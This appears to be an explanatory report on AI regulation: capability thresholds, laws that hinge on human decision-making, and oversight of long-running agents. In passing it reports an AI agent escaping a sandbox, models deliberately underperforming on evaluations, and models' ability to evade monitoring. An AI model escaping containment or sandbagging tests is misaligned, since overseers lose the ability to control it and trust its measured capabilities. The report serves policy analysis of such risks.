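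SB 53 applies before a model reaches customers. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state regular summaries. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

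### What capability can catch

Rules based on intended purpose are hard to apply before a product has one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software safely. A list of uses such as hiring and credit does not clearly cover an agent that its developer is still training. A rule based on capability can cover it, particularly if the rule applies to internal use, as SB 53 does.

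Rules based on capability also cover uses that nobody thought to list. No provider markets a chatbot for designing pathogens, and legislators could not predict every other harmful use of a general-purpose model. If evaluators find that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, the danger exists regardless of how the provider markets the model.

A test based on computation has an advantage over the EU's high-risk test because it does not depend on how the provider describes the system. A developer cannot reduce the computation it has used by changing its marketing material. But developers report their own figures, so somebody has to be able to check them.

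A threshold can also spare smaller companies. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and a figure such as 10²⁶ operations lets most developers see immediately that the law does not apply to them. But the legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which would require more legislation.

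That concession points to a problem with tying a threshold to the frontier. The European Commission says it may update the EU's figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". But a model that can help someone build a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when better models exist. Raising the threshold could leave that model below it without making the model any safer. A law aimed at danger would need to keep some capability limits fixed, such as limits on help with weapons, even as the frontier moves.

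### Why computation is a weak proxy

The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with a dangerous ability, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After two years, another developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold. The Commission might still designate that model under Annex XIII, but only if someone noticed it first.

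Developers can also make models more capable without scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that capability came from larger pretraining. Companies were turning to methods such as "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering. Neither the EU nor the Californian threshold counts that computation, because both measure only the computation used in training.

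One gap that is easier to close involves distillation, the common technique of training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count the computation used to create the large model as well as that used to train the small one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the small model is therefore still a general-purpose model if the large one met the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ operations.

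Testing a model directly avoids relying on a proxy, but a test can underestimate what the model can do. A model may do badly because the testers did not give it the right tools or instructions, or because it holds back. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, notes that capable models "may also moderate their performance". METR runs automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. A legal threshold would make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to prefer a low score.

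### The loan applicant's problem

None of these improvements would help a person if a bank's software wrongly refused them a loan. The European Commission lists credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use. Fitting a simple statistical model to a million past loans, with 20 facts about each borrower, might take about 10¹⁰ operations, a million billion times fewer than the EU's threshold for models. Such software can keep a family from buying a home even though it cannot write a sentence or plan a cyberattack.

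Lowering the threshold enough to cover the credit score would also cover a vast number of spam filters, games and weather forecasts. Legislators would then need another test to tell them apart, and the obvious one is what people use the software for.

Greater capability may reduce the risk of software used to assess people. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants would all repay. A bank would wrongly refuse 150 of them using a crude scoring tool, but only 50 using a more capable one. A law that imposed stricter duties on the more capable tool would give the bank a reason to keep the crude one. The more capable tool might still discriminate, so it would also need checking, but a capability threshold is not a test for discrimination.

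### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of AI capability, is often read as a measure of autonomy. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025.

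A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model can safely work alone. The model may finish much sooner or fail early. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites *MIT Technology Review*'s comment that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex.

Capability is linked to autonomy, however. If a model can complete a long task without help, people could leave it to work alone. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes this work as research on "autonomous capabilities" and says METR wants better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control. But the horizon measures only what a model could do, and it would still be 27 hours if a company had its staff approve each step the model takes.

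Success half the time is also far from reliable. As a simplified picture, suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

where *h* is the horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, the model would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An employer who needs dependable work should therefore look at much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests. An attacker might be satisfied with the headline figure, because five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. The same score can overstate what a model is ready to do at work and understate what it could do for a criminal.

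The figure is imprecise too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had imposed strict duties at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether they applied to that model. The estimate was imprecise partly because the test had too few long tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured how long people took for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November version added longer tasks.

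It also added work that calls for judgment, where models did less well. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in judging whether a recruiter should have interviewed somebody. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore good evidence that a model could carry out a long cyberattack, but weak evidence that it could judge a job applicant fairly.

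### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed using capability for a different purpose, to limit how far companies may develop AI before their safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

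OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they use it to measure how much a model learned in pretraining.

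OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of data, so better prediction shows progress at its source. A common measure might therefore give warning of new abilities that nobody is testing for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

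OpenAI published results for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would take about 11 months to cross the range that Pachocki singled out at the old rate, but about seven weeks at the new one, which is much less time than a legislature usually needs to amend a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may explain the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

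Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1 in 16. If one reads the word as two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. If the other reads it as four tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 2, its perplexity is 2. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks far closer to a limit. Measuring per character would remove this difference if every company used the same text and none had trained on it.

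### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called the proposal valuable, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's.

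| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting the more capable o3 through. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training.

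Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. By adjusting how they train a model, they could make its loss look worse without making it less capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Another concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

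These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki's version refers to "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is most closely related to human control, because measuring it tests whether people could still tell what the model was doing.

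OpenAI's proposal also depends on human control, because Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company would have to stop when its model reached a certain level of capability, and could continue once it had evidence of control. This is sensible because a company can measure a model's abilities long before it knows whether its monitoring will keep working. But Constantin points out that OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Both companies also have a commercial interest in which measure is adopted. For now, the proposal is an idea for an agreement between companies, and is much less definite than Article 51 or SB 53.

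### Where a capability test fits

Capability is a good basis for rules about harms that are hard to cause. Most people cannot design a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or escape determined monitoring, so a model that can do these things, or help someone do them, removes an obstacle to harm. Capability is less useful as a basis where the harmful act is easy and the damage comes from the power of the institution that relies on the model.

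| Possible harm | Would a capability test find it? | Would a list of uses find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives expert help with a biological weapon | Yes, if evaluators test for it | No, because nobody markets the chatbot for this |
| A model evades its developer's monitoring during training | Possibly, unless the model hides the ability | No, because it has no use yet |
| A simple score wrongly denies someone a loan | No | Yes |
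| A highly capable model ranks job applicants unfairly | It would flag the model, but not the unfair ranking | Yes |

In the last case both kinds of rule should apply, with the model's developer and the company that sells the hiring tool each responsible for the risks it can examine. The developer might run excellent tests for cyberattacks and weapons without checking whether the model gives lower scores to women returning from maternity leave. The seller can test for that, but it cannot easily find out whether the underlying model can deceive its developer.

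For the general-purpose models themselves, computation works best as an easy first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. A model that exceeds the threshold but proves harmless should be able to leave the strict class, and a small model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities should enter it. Article 51 allows for both, but the second depends on the Commission finding such models among the growing number below the threshold.

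## What happens under laws that turn on whether a human decides?

Laws that depend on whether a human decides work best when outsiders can easily see who is doing the task, as with driving a car. They work less well in hiring, credit and benefits, where an organisation may be able to avoid the strict rules by having an employee look at the software's output. Human involvement does not settle which systems are high-risk under the AI Act, but it does settle similar questions under several other laws.

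### Decisions "based solely" on software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

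The article still lets an organisation leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

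Article 22 of the GDPR fills part of a gap in the AI Act, whose oversight articles give a benefits claimant no way to contest a fraud score. But Article 22 applies only if the decision is solely automated. In the hypothetical benefits office, an official signs every suspension. If that signature counts as a human decision, the family cannot use Article 22 to demand a proper hearing, even if the official looked at their file for only a few seconds. The family would gain that protection if the office removed the official.

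### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

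This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but denied making a decision, and the lender that had made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed because software produces the score. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. This condition was met because the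 German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judgment places the decision earlier in the process. A bank clerk may still look at the application, but the score already counts as a decision, and the clerk's involvement comes too late to make it a human one. The CJEU explained that treating the score as merely preparatory would create a risk of circumvention of the law and leave people without protection.

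The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring would therefore be unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The German court had considered the exception for decisions authorised by national law, but it seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring was adequate, because that law regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency creates one.

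### How strongly is "strongly"?

The judgment makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a nominal human reviewer, but its test depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how often banks refused people with low scores. The court did not set a percentage of refusals above which a score counts as a decision.

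If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low credit score, the score probably counts as a decision. It may not count as one if another bank also looks at such applicants' income and savings and refuses 60 of every 100. The agency calculates the score in the same way for both banks and may not know how either uses it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, credit-scoring software has the same class whichever bank buys it.

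Agreement is also an imperfect sign of influence. A careful clerk might independently reach the same view as a very accurate score in nearly every case. A score can also distort decisions without determining them. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against their software, so it hardly played a "determining role", the phrase the CJEU used for SCHUFA's score, but it still pushed their choices towards discrimination. The SCHUFA test works well for identifying cases where people follow software almost automatically, but it would probably not cover this kind of influence.

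It is less clear how far the judgment extends beyond credit agencies. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties and that information could get lost between the agency and the bank. A benefits office that builds its own fraud score doesn't have this problem, since it can explain both the score and the suspension. But the broader reasoning, that a score can be a decision if people nearly always act on it, would seem to apply there too. If it does, the family would keep its rights even though the official routinely signs off on the suspension.

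Corrêa and colleagues cite SCHUFA and a case about airline passenger records as two landmark cases in which the CJEU linked meaningful human intervention to fair automated decisions. SCHUFA was about who makes the decision, not how well they make it, and it did not require the lender to prove that its staff corrected mistakes.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

By late October 2026, the EU had not changed Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but that bill was still going through the legislative process. A separate bill in the same package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026.

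The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The practical difference might be small, because "only where" still excludes every other case. But the wording could influence judges in doubtful cases, and people might find it harder to see that they have a right.

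A second change, to the contract exception, would probably matter more. A bank has to decide whether to lend before it can sign a loan agreement, but a clerk could make that decision instead of software. On a strict reading, the bank therefore cannot claim that an automated decision is "necessary". Under the Commission's proposal, it would no longer matter that a person could have made the decision.

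According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among member states in the Council dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. By June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again included a reworded Article 22. This draft again worded the article as a right but kept the looser reading of the contract exception, at least in its preamble. The preamble added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

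The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has a position, as White also explained in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Two of Parliament's committees had published a joint draft in June, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

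A looser contract exception would let more banks lawfully admit that their software decides, so they would have less reason to pretend that a clerk does. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention. The drawback is that banks whose clerks really do assess applications would have less reason to keep those clerks. Which effect is larger depends on how many banks have real reviewers now, and nobody seems to have measured that.

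### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The audit centres on an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category. This is the category's selection rate (the share of its members the tool selects) divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum, so they can keep using a tool with a low ratio, although doing so might breach other laws against discrimination.

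According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit covers the tool's output, and an employer does not have to test whether its recruiters correct that output or make it worse.

Human involvement determines whether an employer needs an audit. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, which the city's 2023 rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from human judgment or other evidence.

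An employer might rate applicants using a software score, a written test and an interview. If the software score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the employer needs an audit. If the software score and the test count for 33% each and the interview for 34%, it probably does not, although most applicants would end up in nearly the same order. Few recruiters assign exact weights. A recruiter who sees the score, reads the CV and forms an overall impression may not know which mattered most.

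Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the results more systematically. 155 student investigators searched 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audits and notices the law requires. Only 18 employers, or about 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about their use of a tool.

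The researchers could not say how many of the employers with no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might use no hiring software, might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters kept enough discretion for the law not to apply, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the researchers called this "null compliance". An applicant who gets no notice has the same problem, because the notice is what would have revealed the tool.

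Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fairly good. But an employer that gets a bad result can decide that its recruiters make the final decision and that the law does not apply, so the published audits may overrepresent good results. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

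In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement of the law. The city department responsible for it had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, although applicants can rarely tell that an employer has used a tool on them.

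Better inspections would catch some of these employers, but the finding identified only "potential" breaches. To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show how much weight recruiters gave to a score, perhaps months after they made the decision. Inspectors would not need to prove this under a law that covered every tool used to score applicants.

### California's definition of human involvement

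California's privacy regulator tried to specify what the human has to do. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties that apply when they use this technology for significant decisions, which are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare.

The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must

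- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

These conditions are much better than the word "solely" alone. The housing clerk with 12 seconds for each applicant can move names on the list, so she or he has some authority. But nobody can analyse an application and its ranking in 12 seconds, so the rules would probably cover the system. A benefits official who understands the score but needs a manager's permission to reject it would fail the third condition.

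Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The definition covers two of them, the power to make a difference and enough knowledge, but it covers attention and motives less fully. The business also does not have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. The radiologists who accepted most of the wrong ratings in Dratsch's experiment could have met all three of the definition's conditions.

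Businesses must notify people whose cases fall under the rules before using the technology. Those people can ask how it reached a decision about them, and they can often opt out. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This gives companies a reason to create a proper appeals process, which may help a wrongly rejected rental applicant more than having a person sign off on the rejection beforehand.

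An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped this part in 2025, so a ranking tool can now fall outside the rules if a recruiter examines its output properly. This exempts businesses that use software carefully, but each business judges for itself, at least at first, whether it qualifies.

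Another Californian regulator, the Civil Rights Council, made the opposite choice for employment. Its rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated systems that make a decision about jobs or "facilitate" human decision-making about them, so they still cover an employer whose recruiter makes the final decision. If a recruiter carefully studies a ranking that puts older applicants at the bottom, the employment rules apply but the privacy rules may not.

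### Who is driving?

The test works better for self-driving cars. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, who is responsible for the driving depends on whether the vehicle can drive itself. A vehicle travels "autonomously" under the Act if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to travel this way safely and legally.

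This combines autonomy with capability. A car that steers itself only while the driver watches the road is not self-driving, however skilful it is, and neither is one that cannot drive itself safely, even if a reckless owner lets it. The government must authorise a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving, and can limit the authorisation to certain places and conditions, such as motorways in dry weather. The Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

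When a vehicle is authorised, a company (the "authorised self-driving entity") must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

The car may issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over. The user keeps the immunity for a set period and is then responsible for the driving again. This is the most delicate part of the scheme, because a user with too little time to take over could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, made responsible only seconds before a crash. But the handover is a definite event, and the car can record when it issued the demand and when the user responded, for investigators to check afterwards.

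A carmaker could still try to keep responsibility with the driver by never applying for authorisation, selling its system as driver assistance, and hinting in its advertising that the driver can relax. The Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to seek authorisation, since many customers would pay to stop watching the road. Employers have no similar reason to disclose that software is choosing their staff.

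The scheme is largely untried. In June 2025 the government said it was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how courts and insurers handle disputed handovers.

### Weapons that select their own targets

In discussions of autonomous weapons, human involvement is part of both the definition of the weapon and the duty on the people who use it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition.

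The definition covers only autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, because these tasks lead directly to someone's death. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects each target.

But a person can be present for these tasks without exercising much judgment. For example, a drone might identify a vehicle as hostile and give its operator ten seconds to approve a strike. The operator sees a blurred image and a confidence score, and approves. Because the drone cannot fire without approval, it may fall outside the definition, even though the operator has no more basis for a decision than the benefits official with a pile of files. If the operator could only veto the strike, the drone would fall within the definition, even if the operator had better images and much more time.

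The American directive partly deals with this by requiring both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The approval button therefore does not remove this duty, but it may spare the developer a special review by senior officials. The directive requires that review for many autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones.

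Governments disagree about whether to require human "judgment" or human "control." A commander might exercise judgment by studying an area, concluding that it contains only military vehicles, and launching a weapon that selects targets among them for an hour. Someone who insists on control might also want the commander to be able to recall the weapon if a school bus arrives. Under the philosophical account of meaningful human control, the weapon itself would also have to respond to the bus.

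States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up a text that most states support. This encourages states to agree on words such as "appropriate", which each government can interpret in its own way.

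### When the test works

The laws differ in what they demand of the human, but also in who first judges whether the human's role is enough.

| Law | When its special rules apply | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision, or produces a score on which a lender draws strongly | The organisation that uses the data |
| Local Law 144 | A tool's output outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | The employer |
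| California's privacy rules | Nobody with enough understanding and authority analyses the output | The business |
| Automated Vehicles Act | A vehicle can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it | The government, before use |

Driving is a continuous task, and at any moment either the person or the car is responsible for it. Responsibility for hiring doesn't divide so clearly. A recruiter might read a score, glance at a CV, remember an earlier applicant and choose someone for reasons that nobody records. It may then be unclear whether a human decided, even if everyone is honest. More inspectors would help to find employers who lie about their methods, but not to classify those whose methods are mixed.

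When a law turns on whether a human decides, the consequences of the answer matter as much as its clarity. Under the British Act, once a vehicle passes the self-driving test, a company takes on the responsibility that the driver gives up. Under Local Law 144, if an employer decides that its recruiters have enough discretion, nobody has to audit the software, which may be just as biased as before. An employer therefore benefits from having a nominal reviewer, even one who never changes a result.

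Legislators can keep the test but reduce the value of evading it. They could apply basic duties, such as bias audits and notices, to every tool that scores applicants, and make only additional duties depend on human involvement. An employer seeking an exemption from an additional duty could also have to prove how its recruiters used the score, with records of both the score and the recruiters' own earlier assessments. Some employers would find this more trouble than complying, so they would have less reason to evade the duty.

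The right to contest a decision is the right least suited to a test of whether a human decided. A person denied a loan or a benefit needs a way to correct a mistake whether software made it alone, a clerk made it, or a clerk copied it from a screen. Article 22 ties that right to the absence of a human, so the CJEU had to read "decision" broadly to preserve it in OQ's case. A right to challenge any significant decision in which a score played a part would have given OQ someone to ask without a court first having to establish how often banks refused loans.

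## Can human oversight work for AI agents that act on their own for hours?

Human oversight can work for these agents if people limit in advance what an agent can do, approve the few actions that would be hard to undo, and can notice and stop a run that goes wrong. Having a person approve every step usually fails because people soon stop reading the requests. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where mistakes are fairly easy to find and reverse, so it applies less well to agents that deal with job applicants or benefits claimants.

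### Why agents are harder to check

A fraud score is one output about one claimant, and an official can review it before anyone acts on it. An agent might take hundreds of steps to finish a task, choose each step as it goes, and take different steps the next time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the harm can lie in the sequence of steps. Reading a customer database and emailing a supplier may each be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked customers' data. Someone who approves only the email may not know what the agent read beforehand.

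Speed also makes oversight harder, since an agent can complete many steps while its overseer is still reading about the first. Using several agents at once adds to the difficulty. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. An overseer who monitors only one of them might not notice that customers are being offered refunds they won't receive.

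Agents also use general tools such as a browser or an email account, so they often have no single intended purpose. This makes them harder to classify and makes it hard for an overseer to say what counts as a mistake. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) imagine an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. No single allocation is correct, so the overseer can't check the agent's choices against a right answer.

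*Regulating AI Agents* describes a small experiment that shows how an agent can fail gradually. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, and the business lost money. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A reviewer would probably have stopped the fish order, but the discounts are harder to catch because any one of them could have been good business.

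### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents built on its models. The data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from customers who connect their own software to Claude.

Half of Claude Code's runs lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures measure actual running time, whereas METR's time horizon measures how long a task would take a person. By August 2026, the company Nuro was running research agents overnight and having staff review the finished code in the morning.

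Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

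That is plausible, but people who interrupt more often do not necessarily catch more mistakes. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Anthropic did not measure how many serious mistakes users missed.

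The agent itself also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful because it involves people without making them watch constantly. However, the agent must recognise its own uncertainty, so it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

People were involved in 87% of the actions customers' own agents took on the simplest tasks, and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million. If that figure is roughly right, people could approve every irreversible action without reviewing the other 99%.

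The data has serious limits. It comes from one company, which sells the agents, and almost half of the customers' actions were in software engineering. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. The company also examined customers' actions one at a time, so it could not detect harm that arises from a sequence of actions. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users' caution may partly reflect that setting.

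Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people remain heavily involved in professional coding. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. Agents could still be working unsupervised for long periods. If a programmer gave an agent directions in the morning, left it alone for hours and corrected the result in the afternoon, the change would still have needed a human.

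### What happens when people approve every action

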